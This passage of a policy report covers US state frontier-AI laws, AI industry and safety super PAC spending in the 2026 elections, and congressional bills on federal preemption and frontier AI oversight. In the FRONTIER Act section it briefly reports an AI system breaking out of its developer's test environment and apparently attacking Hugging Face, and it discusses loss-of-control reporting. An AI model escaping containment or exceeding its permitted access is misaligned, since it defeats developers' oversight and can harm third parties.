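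Outsiders also have no reliable way to tell which models the laws cover. None of the three states requires developers to disclose how much computing power they used, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that independent researchers cannot work it out themselves. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois could ask for the figure.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a largely favorable assessment from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, predicted this weakness. It cited a historical rate of progress that halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained at the threshold 16 months earlier. The law would cover the older, less efficient model but not the new one.

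Legislators still had good reason to choose a computing threshold, because a company can calculate the number before it starts training but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. A lower threshold would keep that advantage. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, according to the think tank Third Way, and lets officials designate models below that line as risky because of what they can do. The model in the example would fall under the European rules without such a designation. Lowering the American threshold would add few burdens for startups, because the revenue test would still exempt them from the frameworks and audits.

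No state agency can change the threshold without its legislature. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation to legislators by January 1, 2027, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028. The first report to legislators from New York's office is due in January 2028, and the first from Illinois's agency in January 2029. If California lowers the threshold and the other two states wait for those reports, the three laws will stop covering the same models.

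## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

In October 2025, the state legislators who wrote two of the AI laws announced within days of each other that they were running for Congress. Scott Wiener, whose SB 53 Governor Newsom had just signed, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, ran for an open seat in New York City. Both districts are so heavily Democratic that the main contest was between Democrats.

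In Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Shakeel Hashim predicted that the industry's new super PACs would target both men, because defeating them would warn other politicians away from AI safety bills. He also thought they had a fundraising advantage, because many people who worried early about AI risk had also joined the industry early and were now rich enough to give the legal maximum of about $7,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently a record for a House candidate.

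Only Congress can cancel state AI laws outright, so both sides of the preemption dispute had reason to spend on congressional campaigns. President Trump's December order against state AI laws gave them another reason. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order defied voters in states as different as California and South Dakota and created a new ideological battleground in the congressional races.

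### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest industry super PAC network, started with about $100 million in August 2025, the month after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute.

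The network works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It follows the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake's method is to build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and give money to actual or potential allies in both parties.

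The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an advertisement called Chris Gober, a Republican supported by American Mission, a "MAGA warrior". This suits a network that wants allies in both parties, since few people would choose a candidate for supporting the preemption of state law. A victory for one of these candidates is therefore almost no evidence of what voters think of preemption.

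### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization is Public First Action, the nonprofit that Brad Carson co-founded. Public First Action funds two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* noted that federal contractors may not give directly to super PACs, which explains why a company with government contracts would give to a nonprofit instead. Gage puts Anthropic's total gifts at $40 million. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs, which individuals are allowed to do.

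According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's money on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's lobbying and issue advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how much other money it had, and as of March Anthropic was its only disclosed donor.

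The first candidates the network supported included Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had withdrawn from the moratorium deal in 2025. Supporting her let the safety groups reward a Republican for opposing preemption. The network also supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, mainly because he favored limits on AI chip exports.

Carson is also president of ARI. A member of Congress who hears from him about preemption knows that his other organization can help pay for the campaigns of the member's allies or opponents. Leading the Future has a similar advantage through its nonprofit, Build American AI, which hosted a reception for Republican senators' chiefs of staff in early 2026. Neither arrangement is unusual in Washington, but Carson's makes it harder to present ARI as simply representing the public.

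Two other committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted AI industry money to become a political liability. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders included Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Both committees mainly attacked candidates rather than promoting them.

### What the federal totals count

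Super PACs report their independent expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Independent expenditures are payments for messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign. According to the FEC data that Gage cites, AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million in independent expenditures by November 6. Groups favoring light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups favoring stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

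The side that wanted stricter rules therefore spent considerably more on candidates, although Leading the Future had begun with far more money. The writer Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers probably differ in which committees they count as AI groups.

Neither total measures the industry's whole political effort. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the election. That figure includes Anthropic's gifts, which Gage counts on the side of safety. The FEC's figures for independent expenditures leave out lobbying, advertisements about legislation that do not mention an election, and most spending on state candidates.

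Despite disclosure rules, it can also be unclear where a super PAC's money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

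### The March primaries in Texas and North Carolina

The two networks chose different kinds of races. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. President Trump had endorsed both, and both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote. In North Carolina, American Mission spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won her primary by about five points. Transformer wrote that these victories let Leading the Future present itself as a winner, though the Texas races had never been close.

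Public First took more risks. The three Texans it supported, Republicans Alexandra Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and Democrat Colin Allred, all went to runoffs. Its Democratic super PAC spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won narrowly. That money is more likely to have affected a result than American Mission's spending in Texas, although the narrow margin does not prove that it did.

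Public First said its candidates would stand up to corporate AI interests, but neither Allred nor Mealer had much of a public record on AI. The network told Transformer that both had expressed "strong views" in private, which voters could not check.

### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future began attacking Bores in November 2025 and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' spending in the primaries.

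Bores campaigned on AI regulation, the issue that had made him a target. In February he published an eight-point plan for federal AI policy, which would have made the RAISE Act national and restored the independent safety testing from an earlier version of the act. It also called for talks with China and a way to shut down AI development in an emergency. "I think this is the national message, period," he told Transformer.

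Leading the Future instead attacked Bores for having worked, before he entered politics, at Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Those contracts are unpopular among Democrats in Manhattan. The attack was odd because one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had quit over the ICE contracts, but Bloomberg reported that he had cited burnout and travel when he left. Politico found that he had kept some Palantir stock until January 2026.

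Three-quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of which came from wealthy people concerned about AI safety. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded a separate super PAC, Dream NYC, which faced questions about whether it was illegally coordinating with his campaign.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Leading the Future had helped keep a leading author of state AI law out of Congress, but the result is hard to read as a verdict on that law because the attack advertisements were about Palantir and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The network gained little if it replaced one supporter of regulation with another. Public First gained even less, since it spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost.

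There is little sign in the states that Bores's defeat made other Democrats more afraid of regulating AI, although Transformer had expected this before the primary. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 within weeks of the primary, and New York legislators introduced a stronger version of the RAISE Act in October. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the money spent on his race had drawn more attention to AI. A losing candidate has reason to say so, but later events fit his account better than they fit Transformer's prediction.

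### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener seemed an equally obvious target. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many of Leading the Future's backers despised him for SB 1047 and SB 53. The article predicted that the network would probably oppose him soon. No campaign on the scale of the one against Bores followed. Public First's Democratic super PAC supported Wiener, and he won the seat in November.

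The industry had little reason to prefer Wiener's rivals, and a super PAC that wanted less regulation might have spent millions to replace him with somebody stricter. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, suggested that Wiener would end up beholden to large technology companies, and publicly asked why Anthropic had released a new model if it was so worried about safety. Connie Chan, another candidate, also emphasized safety.

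The result shows that a politician can write two frontier AI bills and still win a Democratic seat in San Francisco, where the technology industry is a major employer. Such a record might affect a candidate differently in a district evenly split between the parties.

### Races for state office

In February 2026 Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, the first state-level race the network had entered. The departing governor, Ron DeSantis, had spoken out against federal preemption, so a friendlier successor could have been useful to the network even without a change in Congress.

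By August, super PACs on both sides were putting money into state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry committees' purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them. Spending on state legislative races is much harder to total than spending on congressional races, because each state has its own disclosure system. It may also buy more influence per dollar. The $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against one congressional candidate would have been enormous in most state legislative races.

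### The November results

After the New York primary, the industry's network became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged in October that the AI industry's political spending was plainly failing.

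Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Estimates of the network's spending on her range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in press reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table shows the contests with the clearest spending figures, mostly from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

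| Race | Spending by AI-related groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 to $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
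| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
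| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The Colorado race had the most direct connection to state AI law. Evans was one of the two House Republicans who had asked the Trump administration to act against the RAISE Act. Rutinel had help from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that works mainly for AI regulation and is funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

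In Maine, by contrast, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors AI development, spent $810,000 supporting Collins, although she had been one of the few Republican senators to oppose the moratorium while it could still pass. The group apparently cared more about keeping the Senate Republican than about her record on state laws.

### What a win rate can show

Political committees often announce what share of their candidates won, but they can inflate this figure by supporting candidates who are already likely to win. If a committee supports 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, on average 19 will win, and the committee can report a 95 percent success rate even if it influenced no votes.

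Fairshake's spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to support losing candidates. It spent relatively little on each safe race, so the share of races won doesn't reflect where most of the money went.

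All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together attacked in the general election lost. Gage counts eleven defeats, but Jon Husted, the Republican who lost the Ohio Senate race, was on both groups' lists. This record can also mislead, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is the only target whose defeat the wave cannot explain.

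Public First's record shows the same pattern, in which a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the candidate's sponsor did. Its Democrats won, including Wiener and Rutinel. Most of its Republicans lost, including De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques; Ricketts was the exception. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

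A better test would compare candidates who received this money with similar candidates of the same party who did not, measuring both groups' results against earlier forecasts. Even that would not measure influence over legislators, which is part of what the committees are paying for. A safe incumbent who receives $500,000 may remember it when preemption comes to a vote, and one who sees a colleague attacked may avoid the subject. White argues that much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from such fear, and that their losses have reduced it.

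### What polls measured

CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites polling in which 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. These results suggest that Americans are uneasy about AI, but they don't measure support for federal preemption of state AI laws.

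The polls that supporters cited for SB 1047 and the RAISE Act are closer to the subject, but they measured support for particular bills. Answers to questions about preemption are especially sensitive to wording. One pollster could ask about replacing fifty sets of rules with a single national standard, and another about stopping a state from enforcing its own child safety laws. Both describe a real consequence of preemption, and someone who wants strict rules might reasonably favor the first and oppose the second. A poll result therefore means little without the exact question, the sponsor's name, and whether respondents were told that federal rules would replace the state ones.

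In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is the best evidence that the subject mattered in November. But the question combined AI with data centers, which people can oppose because of noise or electricity bills without having a view on frontier models. Voters can also call several issues major factors, including ones that did not change their vote.

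### Competing readings of the election

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) read the result as good news for safety legislation. He wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that industry committees had done poorly and safety committees had "won big". He expected this to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. Transformer's publisher receives funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but Gage reached a similar judgment on the industry's losses.

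Others thought AI played a larger part in the Democratic victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victory at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Much of that anxiety was about data centers. According to Semafor reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

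Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, took a position between these views. They thought AI had probably touched issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and the sense that government serves the wealthy. This position fits the evidence best because it explains why so many candidates attacked data centers and technology money while so few mentioned SB 53 or preemption.

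Politicians in both parties concluded that voters want more AI regulation. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver it. Sean Spicer, President Trump's first press secretary, thought Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and urged them to write Trump's AI accord into law before the next presidential election (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

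Hashim's claim about the safety committees is the weakest part of his reading. The committees lost the race they spent the most on, and most of the Republicans they supported lost in November. Public First had supported candidates in both parties to keep AI safety from becoming one party's issue, but far more of its winning candidates were Democrats than Republicans. Collins, who helped strike the moratorium in 2025, will also leave the Senate.

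The industry's losses are better established, and they weaken the threat Leading the Future relied on. Members of Congress who vote against preemption in 2027 have less reason to expect the network's money to end their careers. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and its donors can easily replace what it spent. It called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and said 2028 would show "who actually cares".

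## The negotiation of a national standard in Congress, March to December 2026

In 2025 Republican leaders twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, offering no federal rules in return. In 2026 members of both parties began to discuss a trade in which Congress would regulate frontier developers and the states would give up some of their power to do so. By the end of November they had produced several drafts but no law.

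### From the White House framework to Mythos

On March 20 the White House published its recommendations for the federal AI law that President Trump's December order had called for. They sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. They asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new federal agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The plan still proposed almost no federal requirements for frontier developers in place of the state laws it would preempt. The technology industry praised it, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

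Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal from a deal had doomed the 2025 moratorium, circulated a broader draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. This was consistent with her earlier position, since she had never opposed preemption itself. She wanted "one federal rulebook for AI" and presented the draft as a way to write Trump's December order into law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft also covered liability, AI model evaluation, young people's safety and training data disclosure. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance as written.

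In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. LawAI's Charlie Bullock thought the announcement changed the administration's position more than anyone else's. Officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Some considered requiring companies to get a license before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine.

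At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had tried to stop the order, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trump had pulled it at the last minute the week before, but his chief of staff and Treasury secretary revived it.

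The government relied on the voluntary approach alone for less than two weeks. On June 12 the administration used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that officials had improvised it under laws written for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The episode gave people who disliked regulation a reason to want a statute, since a statute could limit the government's power over AI companies as well as extend it.

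### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been negotiating for months. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill. On June 4, they and two more members from each party released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported it as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

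The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year. It would also have let the center write binding rules and moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires and report critical safety incidents. They could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

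The audit rules went further than any state's. The center would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and frontier developers would have had to hire one. The auditor would have judged whether a company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, and also whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risk and, if not, what it should change. Auditors would have examined models after training, and no federal agency could have vetoed a release. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* pointed out that this was not a licensing system for models.

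In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covered nearly everything a company does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training goals, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

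Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office named some of the laws that would be affected, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. The office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three state laws.

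### The opposition

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising in Massachusetts before the draft was public, urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Its president, Brad Carson, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum now set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

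Consumer advocates were harsher, and Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". On June 16 state legislators sent Congress the letter that ARI publicized, which opposed the clause. Its signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One of them, Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore, feared that the bill could gut his state's consumer protections, including its data privacy laws.

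That fear is hard to reconcile with a clause limited to model development, in a draft that left ordinary privacy law alone. But if nobody could say how far the clause reached, the state legislators had good reason to want it removed, even without showing that it would cancel a particular privacy law.

The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", and Democrats did not want to give Republicans an achievement before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow.

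### Why Bullock called the draft net-negative

In the most detailed assessment of the draft, Bullock argued that its federal framework for frontier AI safety was the best anyone had introduced in Congress, but that the preemption clause made the draft as a whole worse than no bill.

The praise rests on the argument that Congress should start building a federal regulator before it knows exactly what the regulator will have to do. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may need to regulate it much more heavily. Only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional position to do this, and it cannot build a competent regulator in days or months.

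On this view, the draft's most valuable feature was the power to write rules. Illinois gives no agency explicit authority to set standards for its auditors. A federal agency that licensed auditors could set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of those that ignored them.

Federal officials could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock gave the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California cannot demand more, and although New York's new office has some power to write rules, Bullock doubted that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

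Bullock acknowledged that a regulator's capacity depends on who runs it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock thought the law might still be worth having, because a future secretary, or Lutnick himself after a frightening incident, could use powers the law had already created.

Bullock also found two defects in the federal part. The draft protected whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law, whom state law already protects, but not those who warned of a serious danger that broke no law. It also did not clearly require a company to improve precautions that an auditor found inadequate. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems. One of her aides told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do exactly what the auditor considered necessary.

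The larger objection was to the words "specifically regulating". No existing preemption statute uses them, so courts would have had no direct precedent. The federal law on spam email uses "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws that name the subject in their text. "Specifically regulating" probably covers more than that, but it covers less than "relating to". Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 slaughterhouse case. The Court ruled that California's ban on selling certain meat "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", which federal law barred the state from giving.

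By the same reasoning, the draft would preempt a law that a state called a rule on deployment if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, parts of Texas's AI law, Colorado's new notice-based law and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. It might also have preempted many states' child safety rules for chatbots.

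Bullock was even more concerned about the clause's effect on laws that did not exist yet. The three frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and worsening risks would probably make stronger laws possible in 2027, 2028 and 2029, the years the clause would have covered. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress passed this draft and then did nothing more, the country could be left with rules designed for the models of 2026.

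One-for-one preemption would have changed Bullock's mind. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child safety advocates, would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly preempted only state rules on catastrophic risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

### Taking a deal or holding out

Safety advocates disagreed about the draft because they weighed the risks of delay differently. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Transformer summarized, wanted to begin building federal institutions immediately. Advocates could wait for a Democratic Congress to offer something better, but serious harm might occur first. The Fable decision, which came a week after the draft, strengthened the case for acting immediately. Without a statute, security officials would keep dealing with dangerous models one at a time, partly in secret and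 with few limits on their discretion.

One argument for refusing any such deal is that states had passed three frontier laws and Congress had passed none. Advocates who accepted preemption would give up the only route that had worked in exchange for a federal program that might get little money or attention. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, noted that even a narrower clause would stop states from strengthening their frontier laws, so every later improvement would have to come from Congress. Accepting the draft would also have meant deserting the child safety groups that had helped defeat the moratorium, since it threatened some of their laws without offering federal ones.

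Both sides can appeal to the speed of AI progress. If the next three years are the most dangerous, the country needs a capable federal regulator as soon as possible, but the draft would also have stopped the states from responding during those years. Which matters more depends largely on how well the Commerce Department would have used its new powers. With Lutnick in charge, there was reason to expect a slow start, which would have used up much of the three years. That makes Bullock's position more persuasive than either quick acceptance or flat refusal, because a narrow clause would have started the federal work without making the states depend on its success.

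Hashim thought the argument might not matter in practice, because safety advocates would not decide whether the bill passed. They did have some influence on its next version.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, containing only the frontier safety rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and advocacy groups with improving the bill. Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, apparently the one that attacked Hugging Face.

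The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer. It keeps the states' computing threshold for a frontier model but ties the heavier duties mainly to spending on AI.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
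| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also retain a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. The auditor of a very large developer would have to decide whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the auditor recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the auditor would then say whether that was enough. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action becomes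 compulsory. These provisions are somewhat weaker than the aide's promise that companies would have to do whatever the auditor considered necessary, although an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model, a power that none of the three state laws gives officials. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings. Violations could bring fines of $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison.

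The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Fable decision, but it might not prevent a similar one, because the administration could cite a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

The bill would also fix one of the state laws' main weaknesses by making companies report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were above the computing threshold. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue companies themselves, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

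Section 9 replaces the June draft's clause on model development. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States may still pass generally applicable laws, regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and control their own governments' use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws Section 9 targets. The section is close to the one-for-one preemption Bullock had asked for, but differs in two important ways.

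The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but Section 9 has no end date. States would lose less of their power under Section 9 than under the June draft, but they would not automatically get it back.

The other difference concerns models below the federal threshold. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, whereas Section 9 covers state rules about any "AI model". If California lowered its own threshold to 10^25, a developer could argue that federal law blocked the change even though no federal rule applied to models between the two thresholds. The state could reply that the headings of Section 9 refer to "frontier AI", but that argument is weak. The under secretary could raise the federal threshold but not lower it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models apparently fall below it, so this gap could leave some of the most capable models under neither federal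 nor state rules.

Section 9 targets state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it might also leave room for much stricter laws, such as the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models that New York's legislature passed in 2025. A company challenging such a ban would have to argue that it obstructed the federal system of emergency orders. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the 2000 airbag case, so the state could still lose.

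The bill has no section on whistleblowers, whose protections Bullock had wanted to strengthen. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no vote.

### The Senate talks

By September the Senate was discussing stronger federal powers. Majority Leader John Thune, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 moratorium effort, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Two Senate aides described this requirement as a duty of care. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported the terms, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized them. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe,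 and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

After the 2024 veto of SB 1047 in California, the bill's sponsors gave up its duty of care and its power to block releases. A year after trying to stop states from regulating AI, Cruz was discussing federal rules stricter than any state's. The discussions again tied federal rules to preemption, and the senators published no text showing how much preemption they wanted.

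The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. OpenAI had proposed in June that the federal testing center evaluate the most capable models but have no power to "approve or block deployments". Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, but said in September that the committee might still hold one. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected it to face difficulties.

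Other Democrats began preparing alternatives. In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Trahan's floor

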